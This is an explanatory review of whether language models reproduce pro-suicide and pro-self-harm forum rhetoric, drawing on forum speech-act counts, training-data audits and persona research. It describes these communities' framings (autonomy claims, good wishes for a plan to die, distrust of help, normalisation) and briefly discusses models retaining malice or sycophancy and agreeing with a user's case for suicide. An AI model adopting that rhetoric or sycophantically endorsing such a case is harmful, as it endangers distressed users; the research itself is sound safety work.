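# Whether language models reproduce the rhetoric of pro-suicide and pro-self-harm communities

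## How language models learn ways of speaking

Large language models are programs that write by predicting text. Developers train them on very large collections of writing, much of it from the public web, which includes places where people talk about killing or injuring themselves. Many of these are support forums, whose members try to help one another through a crisis. Members of pro-suicide forums instead treat suicide as an acceptable option, may discuss methods, and often call their position "pro-choice". Similar communities exist for self-harm.

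Do language models reproduce the rhetoric of pro-suicide and pro-self-harm communities, and could a person who writes to a chatbot in despair get a reply that reads as if it came from one of those communities? Readers in distress should contact a local crisis line or emergency service.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that C4, a popular training dataset, contained text from a website with instructions and encouragement for self-harm, though only about 5,400 tokens of it. The paper also cites a press report of a chatbot that may have persuaded a person to self-harm. Training on such text could cause a chatbot to produce similar replies, but these two facts alone don't show that it does. If forum text is the cause, developers can remove it from the data. If the replies come from something else, such as fiction or a general habit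 of agreeing with the user, removing it will change very little. The paper also finds that immunity under Section 230, the US statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post, depends on the technical details of how a system produces its text.

### From web text to an assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, based on the tokens so far. To generate a reply, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so each prediction also depends on the model's earlier output.

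Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of real text and outputs probabilities for the next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next would get a higher probability. This lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log P(actual next token | preceding text). *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that minimises cross-entropy comes as close as it can to the distribution of the text it trained on. Ideally, if human authors follow a certain opening with a certain kind of remark one time in fifty, the model will do so about one time in fifty.

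That objective does not distinguish kind text from harmful text. If the data contain a thread in which one member encourages another to self-harm, the loss falls when the model predicts the encouragement accurately. Accurate prediction requires more than vocabulary. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a web forum discussion requires simulating the participants, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions.

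Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and has not been trained to act as an assistant. Henderson and colleagues note that base models generally do not decline to answer. A base model produces a refusal only where one is a likely continuation of the text.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with example dialogues in which the assistant answers as they want it to, and the model learns to predict those answers. In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm makes the preferred one more probable. Many developers add training on rewards, in which a program scores the model's answers and high-scoring ones become more probable. Marks and colleagues describe all this as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate, though they are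 unsure how complete that account is.

Some evidence for this comes from Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They took 17 published checkpoints, or intermediate versions, of the open model OLMo-3-7B and looked for directions in its internal activations that correspond to traits. These included malice and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and adding one of these early directions to the finished assistant's activations still brought out the trait. Training on example answers weakened only the direction for rudeness. Preference training made malice and sycophancy harder to bring out, and reward training added little to that effect.

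This experiment measured how a model responds when researchers alter its internals, so it doesn't show how often the four traits appear in ordinary conversations, and none of them was about suicide. Still, it suggests that an assistant can retain traits that its post-training discourages.

### Register and rhetoric

A register is what linguists call the way of using language typical of a group or situation, including its vocabulary, tone and habitual rhetorical moves. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) lists purpose, audience and medium among the circumstances that shape a register. Registers can be measured because they differ statistically. A standard method counts 67 features of vocabulary and grammar and identifies which ones rise and fall together across texts. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns are both common in stories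 and both rare in contracts.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word persona only for what persists across everything one speaker writes, above all the speaker's values. Register is different from persona, since the same person may write formally at work and casually with friends.

Register also differs somewhat from rhetoric. Community rhetoric means the arguments, framings and kinds of utterance a community uses to present its view, as distinct from any factual information it passes on. The difference matters here because register labels are coarse. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) used web data that a classifier had sorted into nine main registers, with a single label for discussion forums. A recovery forum and a forum that approves of self-harm would both get that label, and their grammar may be much alike. They differ chiefly in what members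 argue, for instance whether they treat a wish to die as a crisis to get through or as a decision to respect.

Researchers have fairly well established that language models absorb register from their training data. Myntti and colleagues trained small models of 1.71 billion parameters on one register at a time and found striking differences in their scores, but the tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so the scores are weak evidence about style. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested style directly in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They gave models the first 500 words of a human text and compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next. On average, the base version of Llama 3.1 differed from the human text about as much as the second part of a human text differs from its first part. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts.

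Nieth and colleagues object to this kind of test because a model given a long sample only has to continue the pattern. They instead described situations to seven instruction-tuned models, which had to infer the appropriate register. The test covered five registers, from casual conversation to news. Every model deviated from the human baseline, and the larger ones were not reliably closer to it. So assistants are imperfect at producing a register from a description, while at least one base model is very good at continuing one from a sample. The base model's result is more relevant to conversations with distressed people, because a long conversation also gives the model a sample to continue.

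The text that follows a distressed post on a forum is someone else's reply, so a language model predicting that text must also predict who is replying. On a pro-suicide forum, that is another member. In a chat product, formatting markers indicate that the assistant speaks next. The same message can therefore lead a model to predict very different speakers.

### What a "yes" would require

For a chatbot's reply to owe its rhetoric to these communities, four things have to be true:

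1. Their text is in the training data.
2. The model learns its register and rhetoric from that text, which a large model need not do for a very small source.
3. A message from a distressed person calls that way of speaking up, without the person asking for it.
4. Post-training fails to stop it.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the rest. Finding forum text in a dataset shows only that the text was available to learn from. Post-training may not always make harmful encouragement less likely. Henderson and colleagues suggest that such encouragement could be hard to extract from a base model and easier to get from one that has learned to follow instructions accurately.

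A reply can also sound like a pro-suicide or pro-self-harm forum even if the model didn't learn it from that forum. Henderson and colleagues observe that harmful behaviour may arise in a model even when no single text it trained on was problematic. Discussions of the subject therefore need to separate whether a reply resembles the forum's language, whether the model can produce such replies, whether it tends to, and whether the forum is the source. Much of the discussion does not.

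A reply resembles forum writing when it shares features with what forum members write, whereas capacity and propensity are properties of the model. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. A researcher who obtains forum-like text with an elaborate prompt has demonstrated a capacity. To show a propensity, the researcher needs to measure how often the model produces such text in response to messages people ordinarily send. Measuring one does not replace measuring the other. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do with dangerous tools under pressure, found that general capability was largely independent of propensity for unsafe behaviour.

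Attribution is the hardest of the four to establish because it is a claim about how a model that does not exist would behave. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines attributing an output to certain training examples as predicting that a model trained without them would no longer behave that way. Checking the prediction by training a large model again is too expensive, so researchers use substitutes. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds passages in a model's full training data that match its output word for word. A match proves that the words were available to the model, but not that it would have written anything different without them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) retrieves training text that a model represents as similar to its output, and explicitly does not claim that this text caused the output.

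Resemblance can mislead methods that trace a model's answers to its training documents. Yu and colleagues taught a model invented facts so that they knew exactly which documents were responsible for each answer. TRAK, an established attribution method, found some of the right documents at first, but almost none after the researchers added irrelevant documents that imitated the form of the test question.

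Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, identified internal features that make a model behave maliciously and searched a million web documents for those that activate the features most. They found stories of villains and domination. Further training on those documents did not reliably make a model malicious, but training on machine-written question-and-answer pairs made from the same content did. The resemblance between the stories and the malicious behavior is therefore not enough to show that the stories caused it. The experiment does not rule them out as a source either, because a short round of extra training differs from pretraining and the million documents came from a stand-in for the models' undisclosed data.

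### A prompt as evidence about its source

How could a few thousand tokens among billions ever affect a reply? The best simple answer treats the training data as a mixture of sources and the prompt as evidence about which source the text belongs to. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) used this idea to explain how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, and Kang and colleagues apply it to speakers, whose identity and state of mind the text leaves unstated. For a set of sources s:

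P(next | context) = sum over sources s of P(s | context) × P(next | s, context)

The prediction is an average of what would come next in each source, weighted by how probable that source is given the text so far. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) derives these weights from Bayes' rule. Each source's weight is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by how likely the text so far would be in that source.

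Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are three sources: general text with a starting weight of 1, support forums with 0.0001, and pro-suicide forums with 0.000001. A user writes a distressed message that is 1,000 times more likely in either kind of forum than in general text. In a second case, earlier turns of the conversation are also 100 times more likely in pro-suicide forums than in the other two sources, perhaps because the user has already picked up some of those forums' ways of arguing.

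| Source (all numbers invented) | Starting weight | Share after the distressed message | Share if earlier turns also fit the pro-suicide source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | 1 | about 91% | about 83% |
| Support forums | 0.0001 | about 9% | about 8% |
| Pro-suicide forums | 0.000001 | about 0.09% | about 8% |

In the third column, the weights become 1, 0.1 and 0.001, which add up to 1.101, and 0.001 divided by 1.101 is about 0.09%. In the last column, the pro-suicide weight is 0.1 and the total is 1.2.

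Distress in a conversation raises the weight of both kinds of forum by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1 in favour of support forums. The ratio shifts towards pro-suicide forums only when the conversation contains something more common there than on support forums. But the effect of such evidence multiplies with each turn, so a handful of turns can make up for a very small starting weight.

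The same toy example shows why tracing a reply to its source is a separate question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all replies in the pro-suicide source present suicide as a reasonable choice, compared with one in a thousand in everything else. After the distressed message alone, the chance of such a reply is about 0.15%, and roughly two thirds of that comes from the other sources, so deleting the pro-suicide forums would lower it only to 0.1%. In the second case, the chance is about 4.3%, nearly all of it from those forums, and deleting them would also lower it to 0.1%. A reader shown one such reply from each conversation might see no difference between them.

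Post-training loosens the link between the context and the speaker a model imitates. Kang and colleagues describe instruction tuning as making the personality behind the text largely independent of the prompt, so that the assistant's voice keeps nearly all the probability whoever the user is. Their measurements fit this description. Base models predicted human dialogue about as well as their own output, whereas instruction-tuned models predicted their own output very well and human dialogue much less well. It remains an open question whether the assistant's voice stays as probable in a distressed conversation after many turns that suggest a different speaker.

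All of this is a simplification. Ordinary training is "dense", meaning that every document updates the same shared parameters, so the model does not store sources separately and contains no list of sources with weights. The mixture roughly describes how such a model behaves.

Researchers have built models that keep sources apart. *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) trains a separate language model for each domain and combines their predictions by much the same rule. Gururangan and colleagues gave each of eight domains its own block of parameters inside one model, so they could switch a domain off. A dense model has no such blocks. With the Reddit block disabled, their smallest model's perplexity on Reddit text, a measure of how badly it predicts, rose from 34.4 to 47.8. A model retrained without Reddit text scored 51.3. Switching the block off therefore came close to never having trained on the data,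 but the parts that all domains share had also learned from Reddit, and Gururangan and colleagues offer no guarantee that the removed text is fully forgotten.

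## How pro-suicide and pro-self-harm communities write

In the most detailed count so far, members of pro-suicide forums almost never urge one another to die, despite their reputation for doing so. They mostly explain why they believe death is the right answer for themselves, and they exchange practical advice. Anyone who checks a chatbot's replies only for open incitement will therefore miss most of what these communities write.

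### Six things a post can do

Calloway (2025), in *On developing a pragmatic framework to analyse computer-mediated communications*, a doctoral thesis in forensic linguistics, set out to give courts a reliable way to identify language that encourages suicide. The law of England and Wales makes it an offence to encourage or assist suicide, but Calloway argues that it defines neither verb clearly. The thesis therefore borrows from speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed. The theory classifies utterances by what the speaker does in making them, such as promising or warning. Calloway's scheme has six acts:

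- **Promoting** is supporting an idea and casting it in a positive light. Here the idea is suicide itself or a particular way of dying.
- **Assisting** is giving advice or other help with an action.
- **Seeking assistance** is asking for that help.
- **Encouraging** is supporting a person's behaviour and giving them confidence that they can do it.
- **Persuading** is arguing someone out of one state of mind and into another.
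- **Coercing** is using pressure, threats or unequal power, so that people feel obliged to act even if they have not changed their minds.

Each act can favour death or life. For example, a member who tells another that they can recover is encouraging life. A member can perform several acts in a single post.

For the thesis, Calloway obtained about 908,000 posts from one pro-suicide forum and coded 3,000 of them, in consecutive blocks of 500 that covered a variety of threads. For comparison, Calloway used the same scheme to code private messages from two American criminal cases. One set is 2,769 texts between Michelle Carter and her boyfriend in the twelve days before his death in July 2014. The other is the published messages between William Melchert-Dinkel and two people he first contacted on a suicide forum.

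| Act | Forum | Carter messages | Melchert-Dinkel messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting death | 14.92% (619) | 6.77% (185) | 11.04% (36) |
| Assisting death | 14.90% (618) | 5.82% (159) | 5.83% (19) |
| Seeking assistance with death | 10.07% (418) | 1.83% (50) | 0.92% (3) |
| Encouraging death | 1.83% (76) | 2.49% (68) | 2.45% (8) |
| Persuading towards death | 0.05% (2) | 1.43% (39) | 0.31% (1) |
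| Coercing towards death | 0.02% (1) | 3.51% (96) | 0.31% (1) |
| Promoting life | 1.93% (80) | 1.28% (35) | 0.31% (1) |
| Encouraging life | 0.89% (37) | 0.18% (5) | 0 |
| All other acts in favour of life | 0.80% (33) | 0.30% (8) | 0 |

The percentages are shares of all the units Calloway coded, with counts in brackets. On the forum they add up to about 45%, so more than half of the units there contained none of the six acts. Of the 1,884 acts Calloway found there, 1,036 (55%) gave or requested practical help with dying, and 8% were in favour of life.

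### Promotion without pressure

Posts that promote suicide on the forum are mostly about the writer. Members describe illness, isolation, money trouble or the end of a relationship, and present death as the only sure way to end their suffering. Calloway observes that such posts express a personal view and do not openly try to influence anyone, but still present suicide as reasonable to readers. An assistant has no suffering of its own to describe, so to reproduce this rhetoric in a chat, it would have to make the same claim about the user's life, which is more dangerous and less typical of the forum.

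The replies are therefore the closer comparison. For a thesis on the same forum, Sartori collected about 53,000 threads and 700,000 comments from 16,000 users, or roughly 13 comments per thread. A model trained on that text would mostly learn how members answer one another.

Much of that answering is technical. Nearly half of the assisting acts in Calloway's sample (289 of 618) concerned how to carry out a method, and most of the rest concerned choosing a method or equipment and where to get the equipment. Some posts instruct everyone in the thread, while others read like one hobbyist helping another with a problem. Members also warn each other off plans they consider reckless, usually because the person might survive with serious injuries. Calloway counts these warnings as assistance too, because they steer the person towards another method.

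Encouragement is much rarer and mostly takes the form of good wishes and praise for a person's courage. Calloway found 76 instances in favour of death and 37 in favour of life. Some members are therefore wrong to deny that encouragement happens at all, but it is also wrong to say that members encourage everyone.

Members rarely persuade or coerce each other towards death. Calloway's table lists two acts of persuasion and one of coercion, while the accompanying text gives no acts of persuasion and two of coercion. Either way, they are a tiny share of the sample. This is partly because, by definition, only someone who resists can be persuaded or coerced, and most members seem to arrive with their minds made up. Carter's boyfriend did hesitate, and Calloway found that Carter's coercive messages tended to come when he did. Persuasion and coercion together make up about a fifth of the acts in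 those texts.

Melchert-Dinkel's messages contain only one coercive act and, like the forum, consist mainly of promotion and assistance, so coercion may not be typical of private conversation in general. The contrast between the forum and Carter's texts is still relevant to chatbots, because a person who writes to a chatbot in despair may well be undecided, and in that respect is more like Carter's boyfriend than a typical forum member. A reply that pushed such a person towards death would be closer to Carter's texts than to the forum. Those texts are on the public web as a court exhibit, so a model could have encountered that kind of language without training on a forum.

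### Support with conditions

Members do not support every wish to die. Calloway describes them telling people who seem panicked, or whose troubles look temporary, to slow down and think. In nine posts in the sample, members tried to persuade someone to live. They tend to support the decision of people who write calmly, show that they have researched the subject and give reasons that others accept as good.

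A model that learned the forum's habits faithfully would be more likely to respond with discouragement to an openly desperate message and with approval to a composed one. Emotional intensity alone would therefore be a poor way to elicit the forum's most dangerous replies. However, the pattern comes from Calloway's reading of selected exchanges, and nobody has counted how often it holds.

### How far to trust the counts

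Two people coded a sample of 200 forum posts to test the scheme. In the first round, they agreed on the act in 69% of cases, and on both the act and whether it was explicit or implicit in 54.5%. They then tightened the definitions and dropped the explicit–implicit distinction, after which agreement reached 71.5%.

Calloway reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 for that final round. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and researchers often treat 0.61 to 0.8 as substantial. But Calloway estimates chance agreement as one in 13, as though the coders used all 13 labels equally often. The usual formula accounts for how often each label is used, and "none of these" covers more than half of the units. If the 200 test posts had the same mix of labels as the full sample, two coders would agree by chance about 35% of the time, and kappa would be about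 0.56, which is respectable for such material but below the substantial range.

In the first round, the coders disagreed most over how to distinguish promoting, encouraging and assisting. Different coders could easily reverse the order of promotion and assistance, which are nearly tied at the top of the table, but not their lead over coercion.

Sampling is a bigger worry. The 3,000 posts come from six blocks of consecutive posts, so they are not independent. The forum has threads devoted to particular methods, and a block that happens to fall on long technical threads will raise the count of assistance. Calloway's figures are good evidence about which acts are common and which are rare, but weaker evidence about exact proportions.

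Tone was harder to judge than acts. Calloway first tried appraisal theory, a framework for classifying how a text evaluates feelings, people and things, and asked ten researchers to apply it to 24 extracts from the private messages. Their agreement was low, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.29. Any claim that a chatbot "sounds like" one of these communities faces the same difficulty if it rests on readers' impressions of tone.

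### What word counts add

Counting words avoids disagreement between coders but ignores what sentences mean. In *Comparing Indicators of Suicidality Among Users*, Van den Nest, Till and Niederkrotenthaler compared 1,200 threads from seven German-language message boards that were predominantly pro-suicide, neutral or anti-suicide. They used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that matches each word against lists for categories such as emotion or social life, and analysed people who started threads separately from people who replied.

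Pro-suicide boards contained fewer words about emotions, social life, thinking and communication than the other boards did. They contained more words about death and aggression, and more tentative words. Both the people who opened threads and those who replied used fewer emotional and social words. The replies are relevant to chatbots because a chatbot is always the one replying.

Van den Nest and colleagues offer two explanations. The writers on pro-suicide boards may be more suicidal, or they may have different interests and feel different pressures about what to say. Calloway's results somewhat support the second explanation, because a thread full of technical advice will contain few emotional words whatever state its writers are in. The finding on aggression is harder to interpret because word lists don't separate hostility towards another member from descriptions of violence against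 oneself. The finding therefore doesn't contradict the near-absence of coercion in Calloway's sample.

Much writing by suicidal people also contains no practical talk. *Exploring Behavior of People with Suicidal Ideation* examined 560,000 comments in a Chinese online community and labelled 4,489 of them, by 3,039 people, as suicidal. In 73.5% of the suicidal comments, the writer simply expressed suicidal thoughts. Another 11.4% expressed fear of death, 6.8% sought a partner for suicide and 5.9% asked about methods. These figures exclude other users' replies, so they are not directly comparable with Calloway's. But they suggest that pro-suicide forums differ from other places less in their users' wish to die, which people express in many places, than in the replies those users receive.

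### "Pro-choice" as members mean it

Many members reject the label "pro-suicide" because it implies that they want to talk others into dying. They say they discuss living and dying as two options and respect whichever a person chooses. Calloway's counts partly support this, since attempts to change anyone's mind are rare and more of these attempts favour life than death.

In *Representing suicide*, Marsh, Winter and Marzano (2021) give the fullest account of these communities' position. As part of a prevention project, they read 55 threads on a suicide forum, typically with 14 to 30 comments each, and 199 Reddit posts with 1,228 comments. Forum members claimed a universal human right to end their lives when and how they chose. They described opponents as naive and oppressive, and prevention efforts as interference that prolongs suffering.

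Their distrust often comes from experience. Members said they had repeatedly sought help from mental health services and helplines, had not found it useful, and did not intend to try again. Marsh and colleagues call this position "post help-seeking". Someone in this position has already tried the usual services, so a standard helpline referral may seem like proof that nobody is listening. Members also argue that their problems come from offline life, that the forum supports people who want to recover, and that being able to talk openly can itself keep someone alive.

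This last argument has some merit, and Marsh and colleagues decline to settle it. They write that one could construct case studies of members whom the forum protected and of others whom it encouraged. They also point out that respecting a person's choice can indirectly encourage them. For example, someone who announces a plan and receives only good wishes learns that nobody there will object.

Marsh and colleagues report that people who announce on the forum that they will end their lives usually receive wishes of luck and peace. Calloway's figure of 1.83% for encouragement does not contradict this, because it covers everything in the sample, including long technical threads in which nobody announces anything. For a chatbot that receives a message about a plan to die, the replies to announcements are the more relevant part of the forum.

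All the threads in their study concerned one method, which forum members almost always advise against because it traumatises other people and may fail. The study therefore contains an unusual amount of dissuasion, but most of it is against the method rather than suicide, and members often urge the person to find another method. A classifier or a hurried reader could easily mistake such a reply for an attempt to save a life. On Reddit, where some communities restricted talk of methods, people raised the same objections but also asked the poster to talk to them and tried to offer hope.

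### A rhetoric with an opponent

The media scholar Michael Westerlund describes the production of pro-suicide content as a "counter-discourse", a way of talking that a group develops in opposition to the dominant one in society. *Internet Pathways in Suicidality* (Durkee, Hadlaczky and colleagues, 2011), a review that Westerlund co-wrote, contrasts society's view that life should be preserved with the claim on pro-suicide sites that individuals have a right to end it. According to the review, members set themselves apart from the dominant culture by describing suicide in their own way, and this writing gives them an identity. The review also cites earlier work that found an "anti-psychiatric" view on such sites, which present institutions as a threat to a natural right.

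On this reading, the appeal to autonomy depends on distrust of intervention. Claiming a right makes most sense when somebody threatens to take it away, so the text has to include that threat. As well as the vocabulary, a model could learn a standard reply to offers of help, which is to cite the offer itself as evidence that the helper is ignorant or self-interested.

The account fits Marsh and colleagues' material well. It fits Calloway's less completely, because so much of that sample is technical advice that doesn't argue against anyone. Durkee and colleagues report harsher treatment among members, with participants sometimes urging one another to go through with their plans, and insults and bullying occurring alongside comfort and understanding. Forums differ, and those in Durkee and colleagues' review are at least a decade older than Calloway's thesis. There may be no single pro-suicide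 style for a model to reproduce.

### Self-harm communities

Research on self-harm communities rarely studies those that approve of self-harm separately from the rest. Dyson, Hartling and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Review of Social Media Use*, screened 8,173 records and included 26 studies of how young people discuss and view self-harm online. Nearly three quarters of the studies covered discussion forums. Professionals ran some of these forums and many just offered mutual support, so the review describes a mix of communities.

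The most consistent finding is that members supported each other. They offered empathy and encouragement, felt that they belonged, and often moved from receiving help to giving it. The support tended to address feelings more than problems. Members also expected others to give as well as take, and some did not want to let the group down by harming themselves again.

The same warmth can make self-harm seem ordinary. Dyson and colleagues describe a message board studied by Rodham, Gavin and Miles, where replies to accounts of harmful behaviour tended to play down how serious it was. Smithson and colleagues found that members of another forum, set up by professionals, treated self-harm as routine while advising each other on how to do it more safely. Members can normalise self-harm without arguing that it is good if they all respond as though it were a normal part of life, and offer sympathy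 where an alternative might have helped more.

Members of these communities also care a great deal that a person's self-harm comes from real problems and is not a bid for attention. Horne and Wiggins analysed 329 opening posts on suicide boards and identified four ways writers showed they were genuine: they told detailed personal stories, presented themselves as beyond depression, made a rational case for suicide and avoided asking directly for help. Smithson and colleagues noticed that people often acknowledged advice and then rejected it, perhaps because an easily solved problem would not look real.

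A user who writes to a model in the style of these opening posts presents the decision as reasoned and help as beside the point, and so argues against the most obvious helpful reply before the model can give it. A model inclined to agree with its users could endorse that argument even if it had learned nothing from the replies on such boards.

Hostility varies a lot between communities. In one study of four Facebook groups, 21.6% of posts mocked people or encouraged self-harm. Lewis and colleagues read 22,311 comments on self-harm videos and found that viewers rarely mentioned recovery and often expressed admiration. Yet in a survey by Murray and Fox, 41.8% of respondents said that belonging to an online group had reduced their self-harm, and 11.0% said that it had made things worse. These figures are self-reported. One study in the review tracked distress over time, on a forum run by professionals,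 and found that people who used it more in the first month were less distressed in the second and third. But none of the studies followed members over the long term to see whether they harmed themselves more or less, or died by suicide, so the evidence on how the writing affects people is weaker than the evidence on how these groups write.

### Eating-disorder communities

Communities that promote eating disorders show a similar mixture on a larger scale. For *Social Dynamics of Online Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, Lerman, Karnati and colleagues (2023) collected about 2.5 million tweets from October 2022 to March 2023. They searched for terms that earlier research had linked to promoting eating disorders, and for terms about dieting, weight loss and opposition to diet culture.

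They interpret the communities through a three-part model of radicalisation. A person feels they have lost worth and wants to regain it, a narrative justifies extreme behaviour as the way to do so, and a network of like-minded people confirms the narrative. The tweets contained examples of each part. Many users adopted a group identity through hashtags, and posts justified disordered eating, held members to their goals or explained how to hide symptoms from carers. Members also supported each other emotionally, and positive emotions such as joy dominated the pro-eating-disorder tweets, according to emotion-classification software.

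Lerman and colleagues acknowledge that the term "radicalisation" may stigmatise people who are ill, and that they have no evidence that joining these conversations causes or worsens an eating disorder. They also note that similar processes can produce support groups and movements for social justice. The three-part model therefore doesn't distinguish harmful communities from helpful ones, which differ in the behaviour their narratives justify.

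The finding about joy shows that a cheerful, affectionate tone does not mean a conversation is safe. Similarly, on one pro-suicide forum, the members at highest risk wrote with more positive emotion and optimism than the others. Software that screens a chatbot's replies for hostility or gloom could therefore miss a reply that resembles what these communities write.

### What a recovery forum has in common with them

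Alvarez (2021), in *The Suicidal Self in Cyberspace*, studied one of the largest sites for discussing suicide. The site is explicitly devoted to recovery. Its rules let members talk about their struggles but not post specific plans, encourage other people's plans, look for a suicide partner, share methods or describe past attempts in minute detail. Moderators remove text that breaks the rules and give penalty points, and an account with twelve points is closed.

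Alvarez observed the site for 30 weeks and coded 2,119 posts from 131 threads by hand, working alone. Members attributed suicidal feelings to a divided identity, in which a real inner self is cut off from the false one other people see. They linked recovery to reconciling the two selves, finding purpose, caring for others and recognising that every life has value, including their own.

Much of this could also appear on a pro-suicide forum. People in both settings describe despair at length, value being understood by others who have felt the same, and explain suicide in ways that differ from the standard psychiatric account. On the recovery site, though, members treat their support as an addition to professional treatment. The pro-suicide forum also has a recovery section, and Calloway found that members celebrate it, so a single website can contain both kinds of writing.

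Moderation accounts for some of the difference. The recovery site lacks practical advice about dying partly because its rules forbid it, so such advice is a good marker of where a text came from. Sympathy and shared experience are poor markers because nobody on either site has reason to remove them.

### Features to look for in a model's replies

Seven features recur in these studies, but the evidence for them is uneven. Calloway's counts cover two of them, practical help and the presentation of death as a solution, though under broader headings. Evidence for the other five comes mainly from researchers' readings of posts. Normalisation is best documented for self-harm, and the autonomy argument for suicide.

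Most of these features resemble something harmless in supportive conversation, so finding one in a chatbot's reply is very weak evidence that the model is reproducing the communities' rhetoric. Finding several together would be stronger evidence, especially if the reply treats the user's death as an acceptable outcome.

| Feature | How it appears in these communities | Does it also occur in supportive talk? |
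|---|---|---|
| Death as solution | The writer presents death as relief, freedom or the only sure end to suffering | Often in a distressed person's own posts, but supportive replies do not agree |
| Autonomy framing | Suicide is a personal right, and others should respect the decision | Partly: supporters respect a person's choices about care and daily life |
| Even-handed good wishes | The reply wishes the person peace whether they live or die | Good wishes, yes; indifference between the two outcomes, no |
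| Practical help | Members give or request advice on carrying out suicide, or on self-harm and hiding it | Yes, when the help concerns treatment, coping or reducing harm |
| Euphemism | Gentle or coded expressions replace plain words for dying | Yes, in everyday phrases about death; a community's own coinages are more telling |
| Normalisation | Replies treat suicide or self-harm as ordinary and play down its seriousness | Yes, frequently, including on forums that professionals set up |
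| Distrust of intervention | Prevention is naive, oppressive or useless, and offers of help are interference | Partly: people in recovery also criticise services and question psychiatric explanations |

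## How much of this writing is in pretraining data

Language models' training data includes some writing from pro-suicide and pro-self-harm communities, but nobody appears to have measured how much. The two most relevant counts differ by a factor of more than 100,000 for the same dataset, and neither isolates these communities' writing.

### One site in C4

C4 is a filtered copy of a single snapshot, from April 2019, of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted about 156 billion tokens in its 365 million pages. The roughly 5,400 tokens that Henderson and colleagues report from one pro-suicide site therefore make up a share of

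5,400 ÷ 156,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000035%, or about 1 token in 29 million.

The site contributed as much text to C4 as 13 average pages, at about 430 tokens per page. Willison (2023), a programmer, found that his personal blog contributed 189,767 tokens, 35 times as much as the site.

Even so, the few passages from the site are typical of such forums. According to Henderson and colleagues, one gives practical information about methods, and in another, users criticise someone's plan. Such practical help was also among the most common acts in Calloway's sample.

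C4 clearly lacks most of what pro-suicide forums contain. Even at ten tokens per post, the 908,000 posts that Calloway obtained from one forum would come to 9 million tokens, so C4 has less than a thousandth of a forum that size. Part of the reason is that C4 contains nothing written after April 2019. Its filters also drop pages with fewer than five sentences and lines that don't end in punctuation, which must remove a lot of casual conversation. A blocklist of "bad" words removed another 42 billion tokens, but it targets obscene, sexual and hateful language, so a calm post about wanting to die can get through.

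The 5,400 figure comes from a search tool that the Washington Post built for its readers. Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart* explains that the tool adds up tokens for each of 15.7 million web domains. The figure therefore leaves out other pro-suicide sites and posts copied or quoted elsewhere, so it is a minimum. The reporters also found that the 1,000 largest domains account for only 8% of C4's tokens. The rest come from smaller sites, which are too numerous for anyone to read through.

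### A count of harmful pages

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) instead counted harmful pages wherever they appeared. It distinguishes five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. For each kind, a page can be safe, topical or toxic. Topical text discusses a harm, as a news report or clinical guideline does, while toxic text promotes the harm or helps someone carry it out.

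Topical pages about self-inflicted harm include recovery programmes and treatment guidelines, while toxic pages include pro-anorexia communities, instructions for substance abuse and pages that romanticise methods of suicide. A filter that only matches keywords will confuse the two, because suicide-prevention and pro-suicide pages share much of their vocabulary.

Mendu and colleagues used a detailed prompt to have GPT-4o label a million pages from each of Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, a newer filtered dataset also made from Common Crawl.

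| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Topical, self-inflicted harm | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Toxic, all five harms | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, all five harms | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

FineWeb has slightly fewer toxic pages overall than the unfiltered crawl, but nearly twice the share that concern self-inflicted harm. A lower overall toxicity rate therefore doesn't guarantee a lower proportion of this material. One possible reason is that quality filters remove many shopping pages and some pornography, but a fluently written page about extreme dieting resembles the good text they are meant to keep.

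Two experts independently labelled 491 test pages and agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77 (1 would be perfect agreement). Only 12 of the pages were toxic in the self-inflicted harm category. The prompt found 10 of them, a recall of 0.83. Its precision was 0.59, which implies that it also wrongly flagged about seven pages.

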